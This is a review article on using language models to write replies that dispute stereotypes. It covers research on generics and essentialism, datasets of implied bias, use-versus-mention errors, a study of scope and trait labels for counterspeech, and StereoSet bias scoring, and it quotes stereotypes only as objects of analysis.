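# Countering stereotypes and essentialist claims with generated text

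## Stereotypes, essentialism and the idea of answering them

Language models can write replies that dispute biased remarks. Suppose someone posts on a forum that "women are bad at science", and a moderator asks a model for a response. The model could write, "That's a sexist stereotype, and it's wrong," or "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in both physics and chemistry." The first reply denounces the remark without addressing its content. The second disputes the content by naming a woman who was good at science. To do this well, the model has to work out what generalisation the remark conveys, choose some part of it to dispute, and write something true that readers will not take as further support for the belief.

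The Curie reply is true and relevant but weak. The person who made the remark can agree with it entirely and still hold the same view, partly because of how sentences like "women are bad at science" work and partly because of what people tend to believe about the groups in them.

### The main terms

A stereotype is a belief that links a trait to a social group, and that people apply to someone because that person belongs to the group. People often express stereotypes as generics, which are general statements about a kind that don't use a quantifier such as "all", "most" or "some" to specify how many members they cover. "Girls like pink" and "a boy doesn't cry" are both generics. Grammar is not a reliable guide to which statements are generic. Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025) point out in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought* that no form of words is exclusively generic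 in English or any other language. For example, "birds lay eggs" is about birds as a kind, while "birds are singing outside my window" is about a few particular birds.

Essentialism is the belief that members of a group share a deep, fixed nature that makes them alike. In *Childhood Essentialism*, the psychologist Susan Gelman (2025) describes the supposed essence as a placeholder, because people feel sure that something inside a tiger makes it a tiger but don't know what it is. Researchers therefore have to test for the belief indirectly. In one task, children hear about a newborn rabbit that is raised by monkeys and never meets another rabbit, and they say whether the grown animal would rather have carrots or a banana. By the age of four or five, children tend to choose the carrots. This reasoning is sensible for rabbits but leads to mistakes about people. Gelman cites a survey in which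 most Americans agreed with the false claim that any two people of one race are more alike genetically than two people of different races.

Gelman explicitly distinguishes essentialism from stereotyping. Someone can think accountants are dull without believing they are dull by nature, or believe that ethnicity is biologically inherited without having any view about what any ethnic group is like. A reply showing that a trait is rarer than the speaker thinks addresses the stereotype, but it may not change the speaker's belief that the group has a fixed nature.

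A counter-statement is any reply that disputes a stereotype, so both the denunciation and the line about Curie qualify. The term "anti-stereotype" is narrower and means a word or sentence that gives the group a trait contrary to the stereotyped one, such as "women are gifted scientists". Counterspeech is any reply to hateful or harmful speech, whether or not it addresses a stereotype. For example, a reply to a threat is counterspeech even if the threat contains no generalisation to dispute.

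### Why exceptions do not refute a generic

Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) note in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* that people accept "birds fly" while knowing that some birds cannot. A single penguin disproves "all birds fly" but not the generic "birds fly". Similarly, someone who holds a stereotype about women in science can grant that Marie Curie was brilliant and add that there are always exceptions.

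A reply could cite the majority rather than the individual, but a statistic would not always settle the matter, because a majority is neither necessary nor sufficient for a generic to be acceptable. The linguist Ariel Cohen proposed that a generic is by default acceptable when more than half of the group has the feature. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples that don't fit this rule. "Canadians are right-handed" sounds wrong although about 80% of Canadians are, and "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" sounds right although only about 1% do. Cohen also proposed a second, relative reading, on which a generic is acceptable if the feature is more common in this group than in the alternatives. Mosquitoes carry the virus more often than other animals do, but Canadians are no more right-handed than anyone else.

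Replying to a stereotype is harder when it is read as a relative claim. "Most women who take science courses pass them" might be true, but it would not rebut the claim that men do better. To dispute that claim, the reply must compare women with men.

People also infer more from a generic than they require to accept it. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) describe earlier studies of invented animals in which people read a sentence like "Morseths have silver fur" as covering nearly all Morseths, but accepted the same sentence when as few as 10% had silver fur. If this carries over to social groups, a speaker can defend a generic remark with little evidence while the audience takes it as a nearly universal claim.

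The best-known explanation of the mosquito case comes from the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, who holds that generics express a default way of generalising that the mind uses before anything like counting. The default is especially quick when a property is striking, which mostly means dangerous, because failing to avoid a real danger is worse than avoiding a harmless thing. An infected mosquito can kill, so a few bad cases are enough for the generic to sound true. In her 2017 paper *The Original Sin of Cognition*, Leslie applied the idea to prejudice, arguing that a handful of violent acts by members of a minority can lead people to a generic about the whole minority. If this is right, a reply citing the tiny proportion of offenders would not address what persuaded people.

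Recent experiments give this account less support than its fame suggests. Mirabile and her colleagues showed 329 people grids of imaginary Galápagos animals, some with a harmless feature and some with a dangerous one, and asked whether the matching generic was assertable. Danger made the generic more acceptable, but only about as much as raising the feature's frequency by three or four percentage points, and it did not make generics about rare features acceptable. In case people had overlooked the danger in the pictures, a second experiment described it vividly in text (one beetle's sting turned the victim's skin black), but the effect was still small. For a feature that no member of the group had, going from the lowest to the highest danger rating raised the predicted score by at most half a point on a seven-point scale.

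The registered experiment by Hermans and colleagues is a harder test because it independently varied danger, frequency within the group and frequency relative to another group. The final sample of 175 psychology students saw tables of data about pairs of alien groups and rated how justifiable a generic was. Average ratings were 1.40 for common features, −0.16 for intermediate ones and −1.31 for rare ones, and frequency within the group alone accounted for 66% of the variation. Relative frequency had a smaller effect, though the frequencies in the two groups never differed by more than 20 percentage points. Danger made a slight difference at intermediate frequencies (−0.09 against −0.23) but no detectable difference for rare features, where an effect of danger matters most to Leslie's account.

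The evidence is even weaker for human groups. Mirabile and colleagues report that Cella's team tested generics about people and did not find significantly higher acceptance of those describing striking negative traits, even when few members of the group had the trait.

The evidence that people tolerate exceptions to generalisations looks solid, but the evidence that they make a special allowance for dangerous traits looks weak. This mildly favours replies that use numbers, since people who can see the frequencies mostly go by them. However, the participants were shown the frequencies and had no prior opinions about aliens or Galápagos beetles, whereas forum readers already have opinions and don't have the frequencies in front of them.

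### What people infer about the group: the Zarpies experiments

A generic may also affect what people believe about the group beyond the trait in the sentence. The classic evidence is from *Cultural Transmission of Social Essentialism* (2012), by Marjorie Rhodes, Leslie and Christina Tworek. They showed four-year-olds and adults pictures of individuals from an invented kind of people called Zarpies, each with some odd characteristic. The Zarpies varied in race, sex and age, so nothing in their looks suggested a natural group. The wording differed between conditions. As Rhodes and colleagues summarise the design, some participants heard generics ("Zarpies love to eat flowers"), others heard about one labelled individual ("This Zarpie loves to eat flowers"), and others heard no label ("This one loves to eat flowers").

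Participants then answered questions about things nobody had told them, namely whether a Zarpie is born loving flowers and will grow up that way wherever it lives, whether other Zarpies share the habit, and whether a Zarpie could love crackers instead. Those who had heard generics gave more essentialist answers than those who had heard about individuals. In the experiments of this type that the review covers, the effect lasted at least several days and appeared in both adults and children. The 2012 paper also reports an effect in the other direction. Parents whom the researchers had led to hold essentialist beliefs about Zarpies used more generics when talking about them with their children.

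Leshin, Leslie and Rhodes repeated the test on a larger scale in *Does It Matter How We Speak About Social Kinds?* (2021), with 204 children aged roughly four and a half to eight, tested online. They preregistered their predictions and analysis. Generic wording again made a difference, which they linked to two strands of essentialism: the belief that a group's characteristics come from something inside its members, and the belief that those characteristics are inflexible. Such beliefs don't always go together. Gelman mentions, for instance, that children aged six to eight who learn that a characteristic is inborn do not conclude that it cannot change. Because Zarpies are fictional, both studies examined how beliefs form about a group the children had just encountered. Neither tested whether different wording can undo a long-held belief about a real group, such as women.

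Fraker (2023), in *Social Kind Generics and the Dichotomizing Perspective*, collects evidence against the view that generics carry essentialism with them. Adults who heard that the fictional Vawns "believe the sun is their god" expected Vawns to have other things in common, but only those who heard that Vawns have freckles on their feet also inferred a hidden internal cause. In another experiment, all the children heard generics about Zarpies, and half also learned that Zarpies live in a land of giants. Those children were far more inclined to explain new Zarpie habits by the surroundings. For example, one suggested that Zarpies paint sparkling stripes in their hair so that the giants will not step on them.

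Rhodes and colleagues reply with an experiment in which children learned that Zarpies have striped hair because others teach them to paint it. Children who heard this explanation as a generic still essentialised the group more than children who heard it about a single Zarpie. The land-of-giants study held the generic wording constant and varied the context, while the striped-hair study held the explanation constant and varied the wording, so the results are compatible and both context and wording can matter. A reply can therefore give a social explanation for a group difference and still, through its phrasing, encourage readers to treat the group as a natural kind. Generics that counter a stereotype also carry this risk. In *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping*, a study of 192 parent–child pairs, even parents' counter-stereotypic generics predicted essentialism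 in their children.

The philosopher Jennifer Saul calls the focus on generics a mistake in the fight against prejudice. She thinks closely related constructions cause the same problems, and that people who replace a generic with another phrase may wrongly assume the new one is harmless. "Lots of immigrants are criminals" has a quantifier but is hardly an improvement. Her objection matters for anyone building a system to answer stereotypes, because a system that looked only for bare plurals would miss that sentence.

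### Descriptions, prescriptions and compliments

Some stereotypes describe a group and others prescribe how its members should behave. Fraker discusses an example from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, in which a coach tells a young player in tears that "boys don't cry". As a description this is false, as the player's tears show. But the coach means "stop crying", so a statistic on how often boys cry would be irrelevant. A useful reply has to dispute the rule, for example by saying there is nothing wrong with a boy crying.

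Haslanger explains the remark's prescriptive force through essentialism: the remark suggests that not crying is in boys' nature, and that things ought to express their natures. Fraker tests this explanation with the example of an uncle who argues against more generous food benefits by saying that "poor people are lazy". By the same reasoning, the uncle would be suggesting that poor people ought to be lazy, which is clearly not what he means. Fraker instead proposes that a generic about one social group contrasts it with its salient opposite. He relies partly on an experiment about a fictional people, the Twiggums, some of whom move to the mountains and rename themselves Zuttles. Older children and adults who learned in generic terms that Zuttles like pears tended to infer that Twiggums do not. On this view, "women are bad at science" is also a remark about men, and a reply that mentions only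 women does not address that part of it.

The contrast also helps explain what is wrong with positive stereotypes. "Boys are good at maths" compliments boys but implies that girls are worse at it. "Girls are helpful" sounds kind, but it still assigns a trait to people by their group, and it can easily turn into an expectation that girls will do the helping. A model that answered every stereotype by reversing its sentiment would do reasonably well with "women are bad at science" but would answer "girls are helpful" with an insult.

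### Replying instead of deleting

Platforms can remove stereotyping remarks, and for threats and incitement removal is often better than a reply, because every further reader adds to the harm. Much stereotyping, however, breaks no law or platform rule, and "women are bad at science" would stay up on many sites. Removal also doesn't explain what is wrong with a remark, either to the person who wrote it or to readers who have already seen it. An older argument for replying comes from free expression. In *Whitney v. California* (1927), the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that where there is time to expose falsehoods through discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". Writing replies takes labour, which is the practical reason for having a model draft them. Replies also have a drawback, since they keep the remark in view and may repeat it.

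A public reply to a stereotype has two audiences, the speaker and the bystanders. The speaker has already taken a position in front of others and has good reason to look for a way out, which generics readily provide ("I never said all women"). Bystanders have not taken a public position. Some half believe the remark, some reject it, and some belong to the group it is about. Even a bare denunciation can be worth something to them because it shows that someone challenged the remark, but the speaker may read it as an attack and stop listening. A patient question about what the speaker has actually seen might work better with the speaker but look like indulgence to everyone else. Experiments are needed to show whether replies change the beliefs of either audience, and a result for one does not settle the question for the other.

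## Finding the generalisation that a text implies

"Women are bad at science" is an easy case because the sentence states the belief, but many remarks only imply it. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which most listeners will understand to mean that women are less qualified. A reply that addresses only the literal statement about hiring might be that nobody wants to lower the standards. The speaker can agree with that and still believe that women are less qualified.

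Jokes can be even harder. In one from the same collection, a Black pupil throws a paper ball at the bin and misses, and the teacher calls him a disgrace to his race. A reply that teachers shouldn't insult pupils would be true but would miss the premise the joke depends on, that Black people are good at basketball. Mun, Allaway and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Denouncing Hate*, argue for this reason that counterspeech should dispel the implied belief as well as denounce the post. To do that, a system first has to work out what that belief is.

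### Writing the belief down

The usual method is to write the belief as a short sentence with a group, a relation and a quality, such as "women / are / less qualified". Researchers call this the implied statement. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) uses much the same pattern for 6,346 tweets that express hatred indirectly. Two annotators wrote a statement for each tweet.

Sap's team built the largest early collection. They gathered 44,671 posts from Reddit joke forums, Twitter and hate sites such as Stormfront, and had three paid crowd workers in the US or Canada read each one. The workers said whether the post was offensive, whether its author meant to offend, and whether it was sexual. Only those who thought it might be offensive also said whether it targeted a group. If it did, they named the group and wrote two to four stereotypes in simple patterns like "women are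 ...". This produced about 34,000 distinct pairs of a group and a stereotype.

Workers named exactly the same group about 80% of the time, but they phrased the stereotypes in many ways. In *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning*, Allaway, Taneja and colleagues (2023) kept only the cases where two of the three workers had written the same stereotype word for word, which left 227 pairs of a text and a stereotype. Much of the variation is harmless rewording, but some answers differ in meaning. For the basketball joke, one answer was that Black people are good at basketball and another was that they don't take things seriously, and these stereotypes call for different replies.

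Sap and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the statements itself. For the basketball joke it produced "black people are trash", apparently because the post mentions the trash. The model did well when the right answer shared words with the post, but otherwise it tended to produce a generic stereotype about the group. A reply based on a wrong output like this would rebut a claim that the post didn't imply.

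Current models can attempt to find the implied generalisation without special training. *ImpScore* (2024) used a one-line prompt asking GPT for a more explicit version of a hateful sentence, with the example that "it is not a good idea to be trustful of foreigners" becomes "foreigners are not trustful". Unlike the basketball joke, that example is close to a paraphrase. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) reports that both fine-tuned and prompted models still have clear limitations on implicit hate speech, and it puts messages that depend on their context in a separate category.

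Even a correct implied statement doesn't record whether the speaker means all women, most women or women by nature. It also has no separate place for the group the speaker is comparing them with, although "less qualified" makes no sense without one.

### Endorsing a generalisation or mentioning it

A text can state a stereotype in full without endorsing it. Someone answering an antisemitic post might write that the claim "Jews are born greedy" goes back to medieval stereotypes. A system that matched words would find a group and a quality in that sentence and send a rebuttal to someone already rebutting the claim.

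Davani, Gubbi Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *GeniL*, built a dataset for telling these cases apart. They took pairs of a group and a trait, such as French and rude, and searched web text in nine languages for sentences containing both words. Annotators then sorted more than 50,000 sentences into three kinds. "As French they must be rude" promotes a generalisation, "people think the French are very rude" only mentions one, and "My French friends think I am rude" does neither. On average, 5.9% of the sentences in a language contained any generalisation, so a system that flagged every sentence containing both words would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

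The best classifiers scored about 58 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of flagged sentences that do generalise with the share of generalising sentences that are flagged. Random flagging would score about 6, so the classifiers did much better than chance, but not well enough to be used without human review. Scores were around 70 in English and below 20 in Bengali. The dataset also omits generalisations that span two sentences, such as "I met a French man at the train station. Of course, he was rude!"

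General-purpose models have made similar mistakes. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 hateful statements and expert-written replies to them. It wrongly judged that 20% of the replies used the hateful language rather than mentioning it, and it classified 9% as hate speech when asked directly. Prompts that explained the difference between use and mention reduced the errors. GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones probably have lower error rates.

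It is less clear how often the problem arises in ordinary conversation. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) removed the quoted passages and replaced the slurs in counterspeech that people had posted, and found that its toxicity scores barely changed. This rules out quotation and slurs as the main reason for the high scores, but it is weaker evidence about replies that restate a stereotype in their own words, as a good rebuttal often has to.

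Knowing that a text endorses a generalisation isn't enough to decide whether to reply, because "women are gifted scientists" endorses one too. *StereoDetect* (2025) therefore has separate categories for anti-stereotypes and for neutral statements about a group.

### Adding scope and trait

Two earlier studies suggested that using implied statements improves replies. *Distilling Implied Bias from Hate Speech for Counter Narrative Selection* (Akazawa, Tekiroğlu and Guerini, 2023) found that a system selected better ready-made replies when it used the implied statement. For *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF* (2024), Hengle, Kumar and colleagues trained a model first to explain hateful posts (whom they target, what they intend, how they affect people) and then to reply to them. Leaving out the first step lowered most scores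 slightly (argument quality fell from 0.824 to 0.816) and nearly doubled the toxicity score from a low base.

In September 2026, Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, tested whether a model also needs to know what sort of generalisation it is answering. They used 496 hateful messages about women, people of colour, migrants, Jews, Muslims and LGBTQ+ people. The messages were in English, with human translations into Spanish and Italian. Three native speakers of each language labelled every message for

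- whether it expresses hate openly or indirectly;
- whether it contains a stereotype and, if so, whether it states or implies it;
- the scope of the generalisation: universal (no exceptions), majority (most members, or a generic) or essentialist (inherent, biological or fixed);
- the type of trait: intellectual inferiority, moral or criminal threat, economic drain, biological or physical discredit, existential or cultural threat, or cultural backwardness.

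Annotators agreed closely on scope and trait type. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.92 for scope in English, 0.81 in Spanish and 0.77 in Italian, and ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 for trait type. Annotators agreed less on whether a message contained a stereotype (0.54 to 0.68). They found one in the great majority of messages (476 of the 496 in English), and most of the stereotypes were explicit.

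The label for indirect hate looks less reliable than its agreement scores suggest. Annotators marked 41 of the English messages as indirect and 167 of the Spanish ones, which were translations of the English. Translation may have softened some of the wording, but a fourfold difference suggests that the two teams also used different thresholds for calling a message indirect.

The scope label also has a conceptual problem. Its "majority" category, which contains 339 of the English messages, covers both statistical claims and generics. As the mosquito example showed, people can accept a generic without thinking that most of the group has the trait. A model given the label "majority" may therefore be more likely to dispute a proportion that the speaker never had in mind.

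Damo and colleagues trained mBART, a translation-style model, on about 37,000 examples to produce the implied statements. Two annotators checked every output and corrected the bad ones. If a message didn't name its target group but the group could be inferred, they edited the message to name it.

They then had models write replies from four kinds of input: the message alone, the message and the implied statement, the message and the labels, or all three. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used Ministral, Llama and EuroLLM in all three languages, and added one specialised model for Spanish and another for Italian. The prompt gave the labels as category names, without definitions.

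### One message through the four conditions

In one message, the writer complains about "women complaining about work discrimination" and adds that "women have been legalised to work". The annotators labelled the stereotype as "implicit", its scope as "majority" and the trait as "economic drain". The implied statement was "women shouldn't work".

"Women shouldn't work" arguably misstates the message. The speaker says that women may legally work and so have nothing left to complain about, which suggests a belief more like "women complain about discrimination that no longer exists". The statement is also a rule about what women ought to do, and the previous section showed that a rule needs a different kind of answer from a description.

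Ministral's English replies went as follows:

- **Message only** (about 50 words). Legal rights haven't removed the barriers, and women still face wage gaps, unequal promotions and harassment.
- **With the implied statement** (about 50 words). Discrimination persists because of outdated norms, and women's labour has shaped economies for centuries. The reply names no specific form of discrimination.
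- **With the labels** (about 115 words). Pay gaps, poor childcare support and biased hiring persist despite legal protection, and "the real drain" is the cost of discrimination.
- **With both** (about 230 words). Economies grow faster when more women work, Sweden and Norway are prosperous, and women "reinvest 90%" of their earnings in their families and communities.

Three language model judges gave these replies average scores of 4.44, 4.44, 4.56 and 4.94 out of 5. Yet the reply with the highest score is arguably the worst answer to what the speaker said. It argues at length that women should work, which the speaker hadn't denied, and never mentions discrimination at work. It also says that women now have the freedom to participate "without systemic barriers", which nearly concedes the speaker's point. The 90% figure has no source. Both replies written with labels use the word "drain", although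 the message doesn't mention one. The word seems to have come from the trait label, which forum readers would never see.

The first reply, written from the message alone, answers the complaint most directly. This example shows how a wrong implied statement can lead a reply away from the complaint without lowering its score, though one example can't outweigh an average.

### The ratings and what lies behind them

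In the human evaluation, three native speakers of each language rated Ministral's replies to 25 messages on factuality, specificity, effectiveness, correctness of language, safety and cogency, each from 1 to 5. They also picked the reply they preferred for each message. The table gives the average over all six qualities, with the number of preference votes out of 75 in brackets.

| Language | Message only | With implied statement | With labels | With both |
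|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.89 (6) | 3.64 (2) | 4.53 (25) | 4.63 (42) |
| Spanish | 3.57 (3) | 3.60 (8) | 4.43 (31) | 4.34 (33) |
| Italian | 3.82 (2) | 3.56 (0) | 4.21 (15) | 4.68 (58) |

The labels improved the replies a lot, while the implied statement on its own made no difference or made them slightly worse. Adding the implied statement to the labels clearly helped in Italian, but the differences in English and Spanish are too small to mean much with 25 messages. The averages understate the effect of the labels because nearly every reply scored well on language and safety. In English, adding labels to the message raised cogency from 3.24 to 4.36 and factuality from 2.81 to 4.08.

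The judge models, which scored every generation model on the full set, also gave higher scores to the conditions with labels throughout. The overall score was on average 0.53 higher in the two conditions with labels than in the two without. The implied statement had a less consistent effect, raising EuroLLM's English score from 3.35 to 3.75 but lowering Ministral's from 4.56 to 4.38. The judge models' scores agreed poorly with the human ratings on some qualities, including cogency in English (alpha = 0.08), so the human ratings deserve more weight despite the small sample.

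Automatic measures gave similar results. Overlap with human-written replies hardly changed. A separate model estimated the probability that each reply contradicted the message. For Llama in English, this probability rose from 0.15 with only the message to 0.39 with labels and 0.49 with both.

On messages with implicit stereotypes, Ministral's average judge score in English fell from 4.38 to 4.17 when the model received the implied statement and rose to 4.79 when it received the labels. One might expect the implied statement to help most with these messages, since they leave the stereotype unstated.

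The labels may have helped because a model writes better arguments when it is told whether a claim is about most women or about women's nature. A less encouraging explanation is that the extra input led to longer replies with more in them, which the rating scheme rewarded. Damo and colleagues define factuality as the number of specific facts in a reply, and cogency depends partly on the number of arguments. The instructions for the judge models do mention whether facts are correct, but they also cap a reply containing a single fact at 3 out of 5. The judges received only the message and the reply, so they had nothing to check a figure against. A reply with two invented statistics could therefore outscore one with a single true statistic.

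Both explanations are probably partly right. Length alone doesn't easily explain the gain in specificity in Spanish, from 3.03 to 4.31. A condition with deliberately wrong labels, or one that only asked for a longer reply with more facts, would have helped to separate the two. The effectiveness scores are also only raters' estimates of whether a reply would reduce hateful attitudes, since nobody measured the attitudes of people who held the stereotype. The raters were in their twenties, with backgrounds in computing, data science or communication.

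A working system would also have to produce the labels itself, whereas the experiment used labels made by people. Some evidence suggests that models could do this. In *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*, Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025) asked models whether a sentence was about a whole group or an individual, and whether it described a lasting trait or a single action. The models were generally good at identifying and classifying the group term but sometimes misjudged the behaviour or trait attached to it. Larger models and more examples in the prompt improved the results.

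More recent tools divide the task differently. *Not What, But How* (2026) uses a model to check a whole response for a group term, one of four grammatical forms and an enduring trait. The listed forms don't obviously cover sentences like "lots of immigrants are criminals", which Saul warned about. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) splits each post into clauses and labels each one separately, which suits posts that move from an anecdote about one person to a claim about everyone like them.

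Current large models can probably label scope better than the ones Görge and colleagues tested. They may also benefit less from the labels, since a stronger model might work out the scope of a remark without them. Damo's experiment can't show whether machine-made labels would help current models, because it used only small models and gave none of them incorrect machine-made labels.

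## Choosing words that oppose a stereotype

The simplest way to dispute an implied statement is to keep the group and change the trait, so that "millennials are lazy" becomes "millennials are hardworking". A program could do this with a dictionary of antonyms, but it would turn compliments into insults. For example, it would answer "women are nurturing" with "women are neglectful".

Some traits have no usable opposite. In *AfriStereo*, Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,163 stereotypes from 107 volunteers in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria and wrote an opposite for each by hand. "Women are caring" became "women are uncaring". "Warriors" has no natural antonym, so "Maasai are warriors" became "Maasai are not warriors". They wrote these sentences to test language models, where an insulting opposite can still be useful, but neither sentence would work well as a reply to the stereotype.

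### What people write when asked for an anti-stereotype

For *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) paid crowd workers in the US to write the opposites. Each worker received the name of a group and wrote a stereotypical word, an anti-stereotypical word and an unrelated word, then a sentence with a blank that either of the first two words could fill. One item was "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft", "determined" and "fish". Five other workers sorted the options into the three types, and the item stayed in the dataset only if at least three of them agreed, which happened 83% of the time. The dataset has 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion. Half use single words like these, and half use follow-up sentences.

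Words chosen to counter a stereotype are often not dictionary opposites of the stereotypical word, as when "determined" is used to counter "soft". Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, checked 895 word pairs from the public part of StereoSet. They looked up the antonyms of each stereotypical word and of its synonyms, and only 23% of the anti-stereotypes matched one. The true share of opposites is probably a bit higher, since dictionaries miss some that readers would recognise, but most of the workers who wrote the anti-stereotypes clearly weren't choosing direct opposites.

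Workers often seem to have chosen anti-stereotypes that answer a different stereotype about the same group. One worker wrote "aggressive" for Hispanic people and then "hygienic" as the anti-stereotype, which makes sense only if the worker also had "unhygienic" in mind. When Fraser and colleagues averaged the words for each group, the typical stereotype of a football player was "dumb" and the typical anti-stereotype was "weak". A system that copied these choices could answer a remark about aggression by saying that Hispanic people are clean, which would bring up an insult nobody had made.

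Anti-stereotypes can also be negative. Nadeem and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier over the dataset, and it labeled 33% of the anti-stereotypes negative, compared with 41% of the stereotypes.

### Warmth and competence

Fraser and colleagues used the Stereotype Content Model, a theory from social psychology, to describe these choices more systematically. The theory holds that people judge a group mainly on warmth (whether its members mean well) and competence (whether they can act on their intentions). The two dimensions give four quadrants. People tend to admire nurses, whom they see as warm and competent, and pity older people, whom they see as warm but incompetent. They tend to envy rich people, whom they see as competent but cold, and feel contempt for homeless people, whom they see as neither warm nor competent.

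Many stereotypes are therefore mixed, and language models show a similar pattern. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) examined how six recent models rated people from 34 regions. In all six, regions with higher warmth ratings tended to have lower competence ratings, and the correlation was statistically significant in five. Rival theories use other dimensions, as *Artificial Impressions* (2025) notes, but warmth and competence remain a common choice.

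Fraser and colleagues placed words on these dimensions using word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Embeddings alone are a poor guide to opposites. "Smart" and "stupid" turn up in much the same sentences, and Le Beux and colleagues warn that such pairs can come out as highly similar. The solution was to build an axis for each dimension:

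1. Take words that psychologists had already linked to each end of a dimension, such as "friendly" and "sincere" for warmth, and "cold" and "dishonest" for its absence.
2. Average the embeddings of the words at each end, so that the two averages define the axis. Do the same for competence, with words like "smart" and "confident" at one end and "stupid" and "lazy" at the other.
3. Project any other word onto the plane formed by the two axes, which gives it a warmth value and a competence value.

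Of 3,159 words not used to build the axes, the best embeddings put about 85% on the correct side for warmth and 86% for competence. Fraser and colleagues then averaged the stereotypical words for each of 24 groups that psychologists had already studied. Two thirds landed in the quadrant predicted by the earlier surveys. In one mismatch, the surveys placed Arabs in the cold and incompetent quadrant, but the StereoSet words included "dangerous" and "violent", which imply an ability to carry out a plan, so the group landed on the competent side.

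The warmth and competence quadrants didn't reveal a simple rule behind the anti-stereotypes. Apart from the direct antonyms, 30% of the pairs had an anti-stereotype in the opposite quadrant, 21% differed only in warmth, 17% differed only in competence, and 10% had both words in the same quadrant. Workers were more likely to change whichever dimension the stereotypical word was mostly about.

### Countering only the negative half

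For mixed stereotypes, Fraser and colleagues proposed disputing only the unflattering part. The program finds the most positive word on the group's stronger dimension and the most negative word on its weaker one, and joins them as "X but Y". Then it replaces only Y with an antonym. For grandfathers, whom the workers described as warm but not competent, the program first produces "kind but feeble" and then "kind and strong".

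| Group | Typical stereotype | Workers' typical anti-stereotype | "X but Y" | Proposed anti-stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mommy | loving | uncaring | caring but childish | caring and mature |
| Engineer | smart | dumb | intelligent but egotistical | intelligent and altruistic |
| Grandfather | old | young | kind but feeble | kind and strong |
| Software developer | nerdy | dumb | intelligent but unhealthy | intelligent and healthy |

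The proposed words are clearly better than the workers' versions, which include the silly claim that grandfathers are young and the worse claim that mothers are uncaring. The last row seems less convincing. "Intelligent" is a competence word, so "unhealthy" was presumably chosen as the coldest word for software developers, but being unhealthy has little to do with meaning well. The warmth axis may partly measure how unpleasant a word is in general.

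A more serious problem is that the method leaves positive stereotypes in place. Describing mothers as "caring and mature" still implies that they are supposed to be caring. Fraser and colleagues count "all women are nurturing" among the harmful positive stereotypes, but suggest that a group associated only with positive words may not need an anti-stereotype. They warn against treating their output as a new category for people to fit into, and they expected professionals such as teachers and psychologists to decide how to use it.

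They did not test the words on people. They cite psychological studies in which anti-stereotypes reduced measured bias, but those studies used prompts such as pictures, mental imagery and admired public figures, so they provide little evidence about whether reading "kind and strong" changes anyone's view of grandfathers. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025) later measured readers' attitudes, but it tested full-sentence replies.

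Besides writing opposites by hand, Le Beux and colleagues used language models to generate 3,917 more pairs by asking for a positive counter-stereotype to each negative claim. In response to the claim that matatu (minibus) drivers in Kenya drive like maniacs, a model wrote that they are "skilled navigators who keep Nairobi moving". Reviewers who knew the cultures removed obvious problems, but the full validation was unfinished when the paper came out.

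The published examples avoid insults, but some are hard to believe. A reader who has paid a police officer a bribe will not believe that "Nigerian police officers uphold law and order with integrity". Others introduce a different stereotype. In reply to a claim that Wolof women dominate their husbands, the generated text describes them as leaders who "nurture stability" in their families, which is close to the stereotype this section began with. Nearly all the examples are still generics about the group.

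### How StereoSet scores a model

Nadeem and colleagues built StereoSet to measure bias in language models, and researchers still use it for that. The measurement combines two percentages, each averaged over the groups in the dataset:

- The language modelling score (lms) is how often the model gives a higher probability to a meaningful option, whether stereotypical or anti-stereotypical, than to the unrelated one. The ideal is 100.
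- The stereotype score (ss) is how often the model gives a higher probability to the stereotypical option than to the anti-stereotypical one. The ideal is 50.

The combined score is

icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. An ideal model gets 100, a model that picks at random gets 50, and a model that always picks the same side gets 0.

Suppose a model has an lms of 90. Whether its ss is 60 or 40, the smaller of ss and 100 − ss is 40, so its icat is 90 × 40 / 50 = 72. The score therefore penalises a model for favouring anti-stereotypes exactly as much as for favouring stereotypes to the same degree. A model that favoured the anti-stereotype every time would score 0, even though a system for answering stereotypes has to produce anti-stereotypes on request. The score depends on how probable a model rates different descriptions of people, so it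 doesn't measure how well the model can reply to a stereotype.

Including lms stops a weak model from looking fair by accident. In the original tests, RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, had an almost perfect ss of 50.5 but an lms of only 68.2, meaning it often ranked an unrelated word above a sensible one. Of the three sizes of GPT-2 tested, the largest had the best lms, but it also had the strongest preference for stereotypes and the lowest icat.

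### Whether 50% is the right target

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) still uses this target with StereoSet, and *MASCRDM* (2026) says the desired value on a similar test is close to 50 rather than as low as possible. A reasonable argument for this target is that a model that assumes every girl is determined is still judging girls by their group.

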